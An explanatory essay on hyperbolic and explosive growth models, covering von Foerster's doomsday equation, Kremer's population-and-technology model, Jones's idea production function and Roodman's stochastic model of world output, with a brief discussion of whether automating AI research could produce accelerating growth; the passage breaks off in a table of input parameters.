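# Hyperbolic Growth and the Automation of Research

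## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the production of ideas

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, usually stated as a percentage per year. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for the past 150 years, as Jones (2022) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years and grows roughly twentyfold in 150 years. Over a much longer span, growth has sped up. The world economy's earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each, while its size doubled between 2000 and 2019. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, concludes that on average the economy has grown faster the larger it has become.

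Some economists and AI researchers expect growth to speed up again, with no fixed limit, if machines take over research. They argue that new ideas let people produce more from the same labour and materials, the extra output funds more research, and more research yields more ideas. This feedback loop is currently incomplete because research needs people, and in rich countries higher income no longer leads to a larger population. Machines able to do research would complete the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines.

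Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth would then keep accelerating if the feedback is strong enough to overcome new ideas becoming harder to find. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of AI that could do essentially all work, are more cautious about automating research. They conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research would hasten that change but "may not produce it in isolation". Stating such conditions exactly takes two equations, one for growth and one for the production of ideas.

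### Growth that depends on size

Let y stand for the size of the economy and t for time in years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, works from this equation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount y gains per year. On the right, s is a positive constant that scales the growth rate, and B is the scale exponent, which determines how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by y shows that the percentage growth rate equals s·y^B. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^B.

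If B is zero, that factor is one, so the growth rate stays at s whatever the size of the economy. Growth is then exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If B is below zero, the growth rate falls as the economy expands. Output still rises without end, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At B = −1, the economy adds the same absolute amount every year.

A value of B above zero gives hyperbolic growth, which models of this kind also call explosive growth. Starting from a size y0, the solution of the equation is

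y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression in the brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = y0^(−B)/(s·B). Since the exponent outside the brackets is negative, y becomes infinite then. Today's growth rate, g0, equals s·y0^B, so the waiting time simplifies to 1/(B·g0). In an economy growing at 2% a year, y becomes infinite after 50 years if B = 1, 100 years if B = 0.5, and 500 years if B = 0.1.

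When B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from 2% growth, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The table gives the same calculation for other values of B, also starting from 2% growth.

| B | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Growth rate after three doublings | Years to infinity |
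|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41 | 59 | 83 | 0.7% | never |
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 2% | never |
| 0.1 | 33 | 31 | 29 | 2.5% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 21 | 15 | 5.7% | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 16% | 50 |

The economy in the 0.1 row eventually explodes and the one in the 0 row never does, but the two look much alike for a very long time. After a century, the first has grown 9.3-fold and the second 7.4-fold. Knowing that growth is hyperbolic therefore doesn't tell us how soon the economy will explode. That depends on the size of B, which Roodman estimates at 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BCE.

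### What to make of an infinite answer

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date in the formula cannot be a forecast. When B = 1, output after ten doublings is about a thousand times its present level, and the eleventh doubling would take nine days. Something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of energy or the time it takes to build a factory or run an experiment, would matter long before then. The equation must stop applying by the date when its solution becomes infinite, but it may stop applying much earlier, and we can't tell from the equation when.

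In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and, evidently tongue in cheek, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had slowed long before it. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half, because families had fewer children as they grew richer. The curve described the past well, but the forecast wrongly assumed that the growth rate would keep rising with population.

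Roodman takes such results to mean that output may still increase greatly, though it will not become infinite, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause. The same instability could also lead to collapse if expanding production destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

Growth can also accelerate for ever without the economy becoming infinite at any date. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially over time, regardless of the size of the economy. Suppose the rate starts at 2% and doubles every 25 years. After 50 years the economy is about nine times as large and grows at 8% a year. After a century it is some 50,000 times as large and grows at 32%. These figures are hardly more plausible than an infinite economy, but they are finite, as they are at every later date. Each doubling of the economy adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth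 rate (1.9 in this example), whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. The first four doublings take 24, 14, 10 and 8 years. Because the doubling times shrink this slowly, their sum is infinite, so the economy never reaches infinity in finite time.

Roodman points out that a model of population and technology that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988 behaves this way. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, labels the two patterns. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Predictions of a technological "singularity" can mean either type. Aghion and colleagues think the writer Vernor Vinge had the second in mind and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who named the year 2045, the first.

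### Why ideas give increasing returns

The usual economic reason for expecting B to be positive comes from Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth. His *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats technology as unlike any other input because it is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Ordinary goods are rival. A computer can't be on two desks at once, and a surgeon operates on one patient at a time. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each dose uses up ingredients, but the recipe, once found, can be used to save any number of children.

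Suppose a factory makes 1,000 computers a day. To make 2,000, its owner can build an identical factory across the street, with the same machines and equally skilled workers. Both factories can use the same design, so nobody has to invent the computer again. Doubling all the rival inputs, such as people and capital, therefore doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. If the owner also finds a design that lets each factory make twice as many computers, the two together make 4,000. In symbols, with A for ideas and X for all the rival inputs, F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X). Production has increasing returns to scale in ideas and rival inputs together, because doubling both more than doubles output.

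*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) distinguishes a design from the knowledge in a trained person's head. That knowledge is a rival input, since a scientist cannot work on two projects at once. The design is nonrival, so it alone does not need to be replicated.

A computer makes one worker more productive, so income per person depends on the number of computers per worker. Because ideas are nonrival, the first spreadsheet program could help every worker who had a computer, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per person. A larger population can therefore raise income per person, because more people find more ideas and everyone can use them. Michael Kremer built a model of the very long run on this point in 1993.

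Increasing returns produce hyperbolic growth only if inputs also grow when output does. Capital grows with output because people invest part of what they produce, but the number of researchers today mostly does not. How much this matters depends on how research effort turns into ideas.

### The idea production function

Most of the literature uses a form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

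A is the level of technology, usually total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. The left side is how much technology improves per year. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. Some papers multiply the right side by a constant, which changes the pace and the units but not the shape of the path.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the flow of new ideas per year depends on the number of people doing research at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. Researchers may duplicate one another's work, which would put λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number raises the flow by only 41%.

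The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology as R^λ/A^β. If β is zero, as Romer assumed in 1990, the level of technology drops out and a constant number of researchers yields constant percentage growth. If β is above zero, a constant research effort yields slower and slower percentage growth, and holding the growth rate steady takes ever more research. Jones puts β at about 3 for the whole US economy and about 0.2 for Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. With λ = 1, keeping the growth rate steady through each doubling of technology takes eight times the research effort in the first case and 15% more in the second.

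Many papers write the exponent on A as φ (phi) instead of 1 − β, so φ = 1 − β. The φ form emphasizes the number of new ideas per researcher, while the β form emphasizes percentage improvements. When φ is above zero (β below one), past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, an effect economists call standing on shoulders. When φ is below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, just as each catch from a pond with a fixed stock of fish makes the next one harder. A β of 3 corresponds to a φ of −2, so a reader who confuses the two conventions can easily mistake a pessimistic estimate for an optimistic one.

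The returns to research are r = λ/β. If research effort R grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough, technology also settles into constant percentage growth, with its level proportional to R^r. Each doubling of research effort, which also doubles cumulative research, then brings r doublings of technology. With λ = 1 and β = 3, r is 1/3, so technology doubles once for every three doublings of research.

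The value of r depends on how A is measured. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that it may be unclear whether to use a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential as A. Their criterion is that steady exponential growth in research should eventually produce steady exponential growth in the measure. For chess programs, they therefore use the reduction in computing needed to reach a given playing strength, rather than playing strength itself.

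The two equations meet when machines do the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out a simple case. AI systems do all the research, they run on a fixed stock of computing power c, and A measures how much research work the systems get out of each unit of computing. Research effort is then R = c·A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

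dA/dt = c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

which is the growth equation again, with technology in the place of output, c^λ in the place of s, and B equal to λ − β. B is positive exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r is greater than one. In words, a doubling of A doubles the research effort, and if that effort buys more than one further doubling, progress accelerates. If it buys less, A goes on rising, but at a falling percentage rate. Aghion and colleagues solve the same equation for λ = 1, where B is simply φ.

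Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but how soon technology would reach infinity depends on the difference λ − β. Suppose two fields both have r = 1.25, but one has λ = 1 and β = 0.8 and the other has λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. If technology in both is improving at 50% a year, the formula predicts that it will reach infinity in 10 years in the first field and 20 years in the second.

The threshold of one is specific to this set-up. If the stock of computing power also grows, research effort can rise faster than A does, and acceleration becomes possible at a lower r. Epoch AI also notes that the simple model assumes thinking is the only input to better software. Experiments need computing power as well, and if better software does little to reduce that need, the model makes the loop look stronger than it is.

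## How a larger population could speed up invention

For most of history, people may have been part of a feedback loop like the one between AI systems and software. Better technology produced more food, more food kept more people alive, and a few of the additional people invented better technology. If the loop was strong enough, the population should have grown faster as it got larger.

### The doomsday equation

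Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be an exception because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could deal better with natural hazards, raise its living standards and so grow faster. To test this, they let the growth rate rise with a power of population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

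N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. In the notation of the growth equation, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The growth rate is therefore almost exactly proportional to population.

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, draws on von Foerster's archived papers and finds a serious purpose behind the joke. If cooperation had freed people from the famine and disease that kept population in check, they would have to limit births themselves. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would halve the birth rate.

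For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published an update titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarizes a look back at the forecast by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to him, the formula did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low.

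World population fell behind the hyperbolic curve from about 1993, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts, and the birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level. The formula gives about 480 billion people for 1 July 2026. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) uses UN projections to put the number at 8.30 billion, growing by 0.83% a year. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

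The physicist Victor Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) uses figures up to 2023 and finds that population grew hyperbolically from about 1700 to 2000, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. With a correction that prevents infinity, the curve instead peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The UN estimate had already reached that number in 2025, with growth still near 1% a year. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but the difference is too small to make a peak at that height plausible.

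Extrapolation would also have failed long before 1960. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the growth that followed the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Von Foerster and colleagues did not explain how a larger population raised living standards, so they could not tell when the relationship might change.

### From more people to more inventions

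The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more potential inventors, who also invent more per head when they live close together, as in cities. Julian Simon developed the argument about the number of inventors in two later books. Ester Boserup proposed in 1965 that people adopt new farming methods out of necessity, when the old ones can no longer feed them all. In 1988 Ronald Lee combined Boserup's idea with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population, and the combination gave accelerating growth.

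Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, kept Lee's structure but preferred Kuznets's mechanism. Incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history, but if necessity drove invention, people should have invented less as they grew richer.

Kremer starts with an equation for output, Y, which depends on technology, A, the number of people, p, and land, T:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

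The exponent α lies between zero and one, and 1 − α is the share of land in production. Kremer sets T, the amount of land, to one because it is fixed. Dividing output by the population p gives income per person, y = A·p^(α−1). Better technology raises income per person, and a larger population lowers it because more people have to work the same land.

The next step comes from Malthus. When income is above a certain level, ȳ, more children survive and population grows. When income is below that level, population shrinks. Population therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which happens at

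p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share. At that share, population grows with the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 33% more people at the same income.

Economists have since tested this Malthusian half of the loop separately. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500, using differences in land productivity and technology that did not result from population or income. Places with better land or technology had denser populations but not detectably higher incomes, as the theory predicts. The test doesn't cover the other half, in which people produce technology.

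For that half, Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because inventions are nonrival, everyone can use each one, and technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g stands for research productivity per person. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, so there is neither duplicated effort nor diminishing returns.

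Since p is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1−α), the percentage growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology. Substituting g·p for the growth rate of technology gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]·p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the growth equation with B = 1. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, the same Malthusian mechanism would make population grow exponentially.

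### How much diminishing returns matter

Few economists would now assume that β is zero. Kremer also works through the more general equation, following an early draft by Charles Jones, and in the notation used here the result is

B = λ − β·(1−α)

Diminishing returns still slow the loop, but their effect is multiplied by land's share, which makes it smaller. With λ = 1 and a land share of one-third, B is 2/3 if β = 1, meaning that each invention adds a constant absolute amount to technology. If β = 3, the figure Jones gives for the modern US economy, B is zero and growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic.

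Kremer notes that land matters less once the model includes capital that grows with the economy. With a land share of 0.1, the same two values of β give B = 0.9 and B = 0.7. The loop accelerates whenever the returns to research, r, exceed land's share, whereas r had to exceed one for AI systems running on a fixed stock of computing power.

The threshold is lower because feeding twice as many people takes only a 26% improvement in technology if land's share is one-third, and 7% if it is a tenth. The number of potential inventors doubles while technology, and with it the difficulty of further progress, rises only a little. In the software case, A must double to double the research effort. Population growth could therefore have accelerated in the past even if returns to research were far too low for software progress to accelerate on its own.

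An obvious objection is that the most populous countries have not been the most inventive. Kremer answers that technology spreads, so what counts is the number of people who share ideas, which may be much larger than a country's population. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, but it uses inventions from all over the world.

Kremer also considers the case where people invent more when they are richer, which might explain low research output in poor, crowded countries. Adding people to such a country lowers income, but this can lower total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. If the model includes capital, that chance has to rise faster than the seventh power of income. The effect disappears in the long run, because population grows in response to better technology,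 leaving income per head about where it was.

The assumption of constant income does not hold for the last two centuries. In Kremer's fuller model, population lags behind technology, so income rises slowly. Eventually richer families have fewer children, and this weakens the feedback between population and technology. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) builds a model to match both the long period when living standards hardly rose and the sudden increase that followed.

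### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the prediction on 38 estimates of world population from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990, which give 37 periods of growth. The oldest figures come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and later ones mostly from the UN. The early figures are very rough, but random errors would tend to hide the relationship rather than create it.

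In a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data, each additional billion people goes with 0.52 percentage points more growth per year (standard error 0.026). The line passes almost exactly through zero, as a proportional relationship requires. The 1960 doomsday curve implies nearly the same slope, 0.56. If land's share is one-third, the regression implies that a billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year. The table compares some of Kremer's growth rates with a rate of 0.52% per billion people.

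| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year at 0.52% per billion | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 1–200 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1300–1400 | 360 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1950–1960 | 2,516 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The line relating population growth to population size is roughly right over a range in which population grew a thousandfold. It misses the Black Death of the fourteenth century, and by the 1980s it is too high because fertility had started to fall. Growth was already rising before the industrial era. It averaged less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Three other sets of population estimates also show growth rising with population,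 although one of them has only five periods.

The straight line assumes that B = 1. When Kremer estimated this exponent from the data, the result depended on whether he gave more weight to long periods, over which random shocks average out, and whether he dropped the periods starting in 1970 and 1980, when richer families were already having fewer children. With weights and without those two periods, B is 1.22 for the remaining 35 periods, with a standard error of 0.112. Roodman cites this estimate. Including the last two periods lowers it to 1.03. Without weights, B is 1.43 for all 37 periods and 0.91 for the 35.

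Kremer warns that the data do not determine the exponent precisely, and advises taking the figures "with a grain of salt". This uncertainty has a large effect on extrapolations. Starting from 2% growth, the time to infinity is 35 years at B = 1.43 and 55 years at B = 0.91.

Roodman also criticizes Kremer's method for attaching a separate random error to each period's growth. In an accelerating process, a shock also affects later periods. An epidemic that kills a third of the population slows growth afterwards, because fewer people are left to invent things. This effect builds up differently over ten years than over a thousand, and Kremer's equation doesn't include that difference. Even the standard error of 0.112 therefore comes from a statistical model that doesn't quite fit the theory.

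All four estimates are well above zero, but they are hard to reconcile with strongly diminishing returns. If λ is 1, a B of about 1 means that β must be close to zero. Kremer avoids assuming λ = 1 by combining B = 1 with modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population. With land's share at one-third, that gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 means that inventors become more productive when there are more of them. This β is only a fifth of Jones's estimate for the modern US economy. Either research has become harder since, or land mattered less than Kremer assumed, or the simple equation doesn't describe both eras.

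A more basic doubt is whether population causes the acceleration at all. Technology might instead have accelerated on its own, with each invention making the next more likely regardless of population size. Kremer calculates that, with λ = 0 and land's share at one-third, β would have to be −3, meaning that each doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times faster. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and growth did not speed up.

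That excludes the simplest version of the alternative. A version in which the effect was strong until recently and then faded would still fit the data, and Kremer rejects it only because he finds it less plausible. He also concedes that some exponential time trends explain the growth rates so well that population adds no explanatory power. World totals alone can't settle the question, because population and technology both rose over time.

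### Regions that lost contact

Kremer's second test avoids this problem by comparing places at the same date. As the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between the continents, though the dates vary by place. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island near Tasmania then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and so more potential inventors. They should therefore have had better technology and denser populations by 1500, whereas land area should have made no difference if invention didn't depend on population.

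| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | not given |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had agriculture, cities, and the Aztec and Maya calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, according to an account by Jared Diamond that Kremer relies on. Archaeological finds show that Tasmanians once made bone tools but later lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out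 about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so the chance of this one arising at random is 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. These odds assume that nothing else connects a region's size with its technology, which is doubtful. The larger land masses also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate, and farming might have made them more advanced even if the number of inventors didn't matter. Kremer mentions differences in land quality and in the date of separation. Five cases are too few to adjust for several such differences at once, and no more can be added.

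The loss of tools in Tasmania is harder to explain by a lack of suitable crops. People stopped making a tool they had known how to make, which suggests that a small group can lose knowledge as well as fail to add to it. Kremer treats such losses as a special case and leaves them out of the main model.

Ancient Britain and Japan give weaker support, since their isolation was never complete. Britain fell behind the European mainland after the sea separated them around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought agriculture around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE, which fits the idea that technological progress depends on the number of people in contact.

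Population densities fit the model less well than technology does. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, where more than half the land is inhospitable desert. The last column of the table gives the densities Kremer calculated from the model. He assumed that every region had the same density in 10,000 BCE and set research productivity so that the Old World would reach its actual density in 1500. The model then correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change, but its prediction for the Americas is only about a sixth of the actual density.

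Matching the Old World also requires the growth rate to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, over six times the slope from the world totals. With that value, the Old World's population would have become infinite in the 1570s. Kremer suggests that the starting population may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa, which had very little contact across the Sahara, should count as a separate region. Making both changes raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, still little more than half the actual figure. Small changes in the starting figures greatly alter the predicted densities this close to the date when the population becomes infinite.

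## A statistical model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Kremer used population because he had no output series of comparable length. Over the last two centuries, population and output have diverged as incomes rose and families shrank. Roodman therefore uses gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He also replaces Kremer's regression with a model in which chance events have lasting effects. The paper dates from June 2020 and appeared on a preprint server in May 2026. Its data end in 2019, so the years since then provide a small test of the model.

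Forecasters usually start from current conditions. They expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less because population growth is slowing, poor countries will eventually finish catching up, and US income per person has long grown at a steady rate. Roodman adds an outside view, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before. He asks how the growth rate has changed as the economy got larger. He doesn't claim that the answer should override other forecasts.

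### Putting a value on ancient output

Each GWP figure is population multiplied by average income, in 1990 dollars. For population up to 1400, Roodman uses the same atlas as Kremer. Most of the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated them for the years 1 and 1000 and for many dates from 1500 on. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year, so output for 4 million people is $1.6 billion. He fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise in step with population. After 2010 he applies growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the series ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

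His preferred estimate uses 36 dates, 21 of them before 1500, and Maddison estimated income per person for only two of those 21. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, population in the series rises 42-fold and income per person rises 17%. The early part of the series therefore mostly repeats Kremer's population data, so it is not separate evidence that growth accelerated.

The interpolation also gets some periods wrong. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the land, but in this series world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400. To allow for such errors, Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

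### Letting shocks carry forward

Suppose an economy of size 100 grows by 10% in five years, and its growth rate is proportional to its size (B = 1). It reaches 110, then grows by 11% over the next five years to 122. If a plague reduces growth in the first five years by 30 percentage points, the economy instead shrinks to 80, then grows by only 8% to 86. After five years it is 27% smaller than it would have been without the plague, and after ten years it is 29% smaller, even with no further shocks.

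Kremer's regression leaves this out, because it gives each period's growth a separate random error. If such an equation holds for five-year periods, it can't also hold for ten-year periods, since the error from the first five years alters growth in the next five.

Roodman avoids the problem with a stochastic differential equation, which adds a small random shock at every moment. Financial economists use equations of this type for share prices. With y for GWP, his is

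dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·y^(1+B/2)·dW

The first term in the brackets is the earlier growth equation. The second, with δ below zero, is a constant rate of loss, as when tools wear out or people forget skills. In the last term, dW is a random step that averages zero and is independent of all earlier steps, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes y, and later growth starts from the new value. Combining these changes over time gives a probability distribution for output after any interval, so the same equation applies to a gap of 5,000 years or nine years.

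The exponent 1 + B/2 was chosen for convenience because it allows an exact solution. It also fixes how shocks grow with the economy, which Roodman warns may misstate how random history has been.

He tested both methods on artificial histories generated by his equation with B set to 0.552. Estimates of B from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his own. The test favored his method because the artificial data satisfied its assumptions exactly, but it does indicate how much precision Kremer's method loses if the equation is right.

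### The estimates

In Roodman's preferred version, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%. The rate of loss, δ, is almost zero. A statistical test firmly rejects the alternative in which growth is exponential apart from random shocks.

Simulated histories that start from the output of 10,000 BCE vary widely. Of the twenty Roodman shows, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE. Across 10,000 simulations, actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This is a good fit, but he estimated the equation from the same GWP figures, which made a good fit more likely.

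When the simulations start from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69. When B is above zero, output in this equation either becomes infinite or shrinks towards zero. To shrink for good, the world economy would have to fall from $73.6 trillion to around $69 million, where losses outweigh growth, and 10^−69 is the chance that random shocks cause such a fall. Permanent growth of 3% a year is impossible in the model, so this figure does not measure how likely it is.

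### Where the model fits badly

A stricter test uses only the data available before each date. When Roodman fits the equation to figures up to 1700 and simulates forward, actual output in 1820 lies at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions include the start of the industrial revolution. The four percentiles since 1990 are all low. If the equation were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no relation between one and the next. In the preferred version, Roodman finds a correlation between successive percentiles that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the equation predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower.

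The table shows that the estimates also depend on the choice of data. The GWP series uses either annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950. Roodman prefers ten-yearly figures because annual booms and slumps may hide the long-term trend. The last three rows start in 10,000 BCE and also use ten-yearly figures after 1950.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
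| GWP from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 |
| French output per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 |

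B is well above zero in every row, but the explosion date varies by decades between rows. For population, B is about half the 1.03 that Kremer found when he used all his periods, and the date is much later, probably because of the fall in fertility. The equation works badly for income per person. When it is fitted to world or French income per person and started from 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes before 6600 BCE.

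If the simulation starts in 1 million BCE and the data include every year after 1950, humanity has a 98% chance of never taking off. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, but Roodman thinks a likelier explanation, at least in part, is that a single equation can't cover the time both before and after people developed language.

Errors in the ancient figures matter less. Cutting the figures by up to 63%, with the largest cuts to the oldest, lowers B to 0.49, and raising them by the same factors increases it to 0.62. The median year stays between 2043 and 2050. Replacing Roodman's GWP figures with an older series by the economist Brad De Long has a larger effect. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's series gives a median year of 2031 and De Long's gives 2022.

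### What has happened since 2019

The preferred estimates imply growth of about 7% a year for an economy the size of the world's in 2019. Actual growth that year was 3.0%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Output fell by 2.7% in the pandemic year 2020, rose by 6.7% in 2021, and grew by between 3.3% and 3.8% a year from 2022 to 2024. The IMF's October estimate for 2025, the latest full year, is 3.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF expects 3.1% for 2026.

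Together these rates put output in 2025 about 19% above its 2019 level, at $88 trillion in the units of Roodman's series. The model's median for 2025, calculated from his published estimates, is about 55% above 2019, at $114 trillion. Output has therefore grown roughly a third as much as the model's median prediction.

This is still within the model's range, which includes about an 18% chance of growth this low or lower by 2025. But that range is implausibly wide. At the economy's 2019 size, a typical random shock in the model moves growth by about 10 percentage points in a single year, while actual annual growth has stayed between −3% and 7.5% since 1950. If the model had the same central prediction but realistic shocks, actual growth would have fallen well outside its range.

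Slow growth also postpones the predicted explosion. Restarting the equation from actual output in 2025, without re-estimating it, moves the median year of the explosion from 2047 to about 2050. The median wait was 31 years with data up to 2000, 28 years from 2019, and 25 years from 2025, so it has shortened by only about six years in a quarter of a century.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

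The standard economic models are a natural alternative if the fitted equation overpredicts recent growth, but Roodman argues that they produce constant growth because economists assume it. In the model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, people reinvest output in capital, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output doesn't affect. This assumption is hard to defend over thousands of years, since richer societies could feed more people and spend more on invention.

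Roodman therefore lets every input except natural resources depend on output. Production is

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

where A is technology, K capital, P population, H skills, and R natural resources, which he first holds fixed at one. Each of the other inputs gains from a share of output and loses a constant fraction of itself every year. The table gives his illustrative values. He bases the shares of output on current world spending, while the other values come from earlier studies or are rough choices.

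| Input | Share of output invested in it | Lost each year | Exponent on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 20% | 2% | −0.1 |
| Skills | 4% | 2% | 0.1 |

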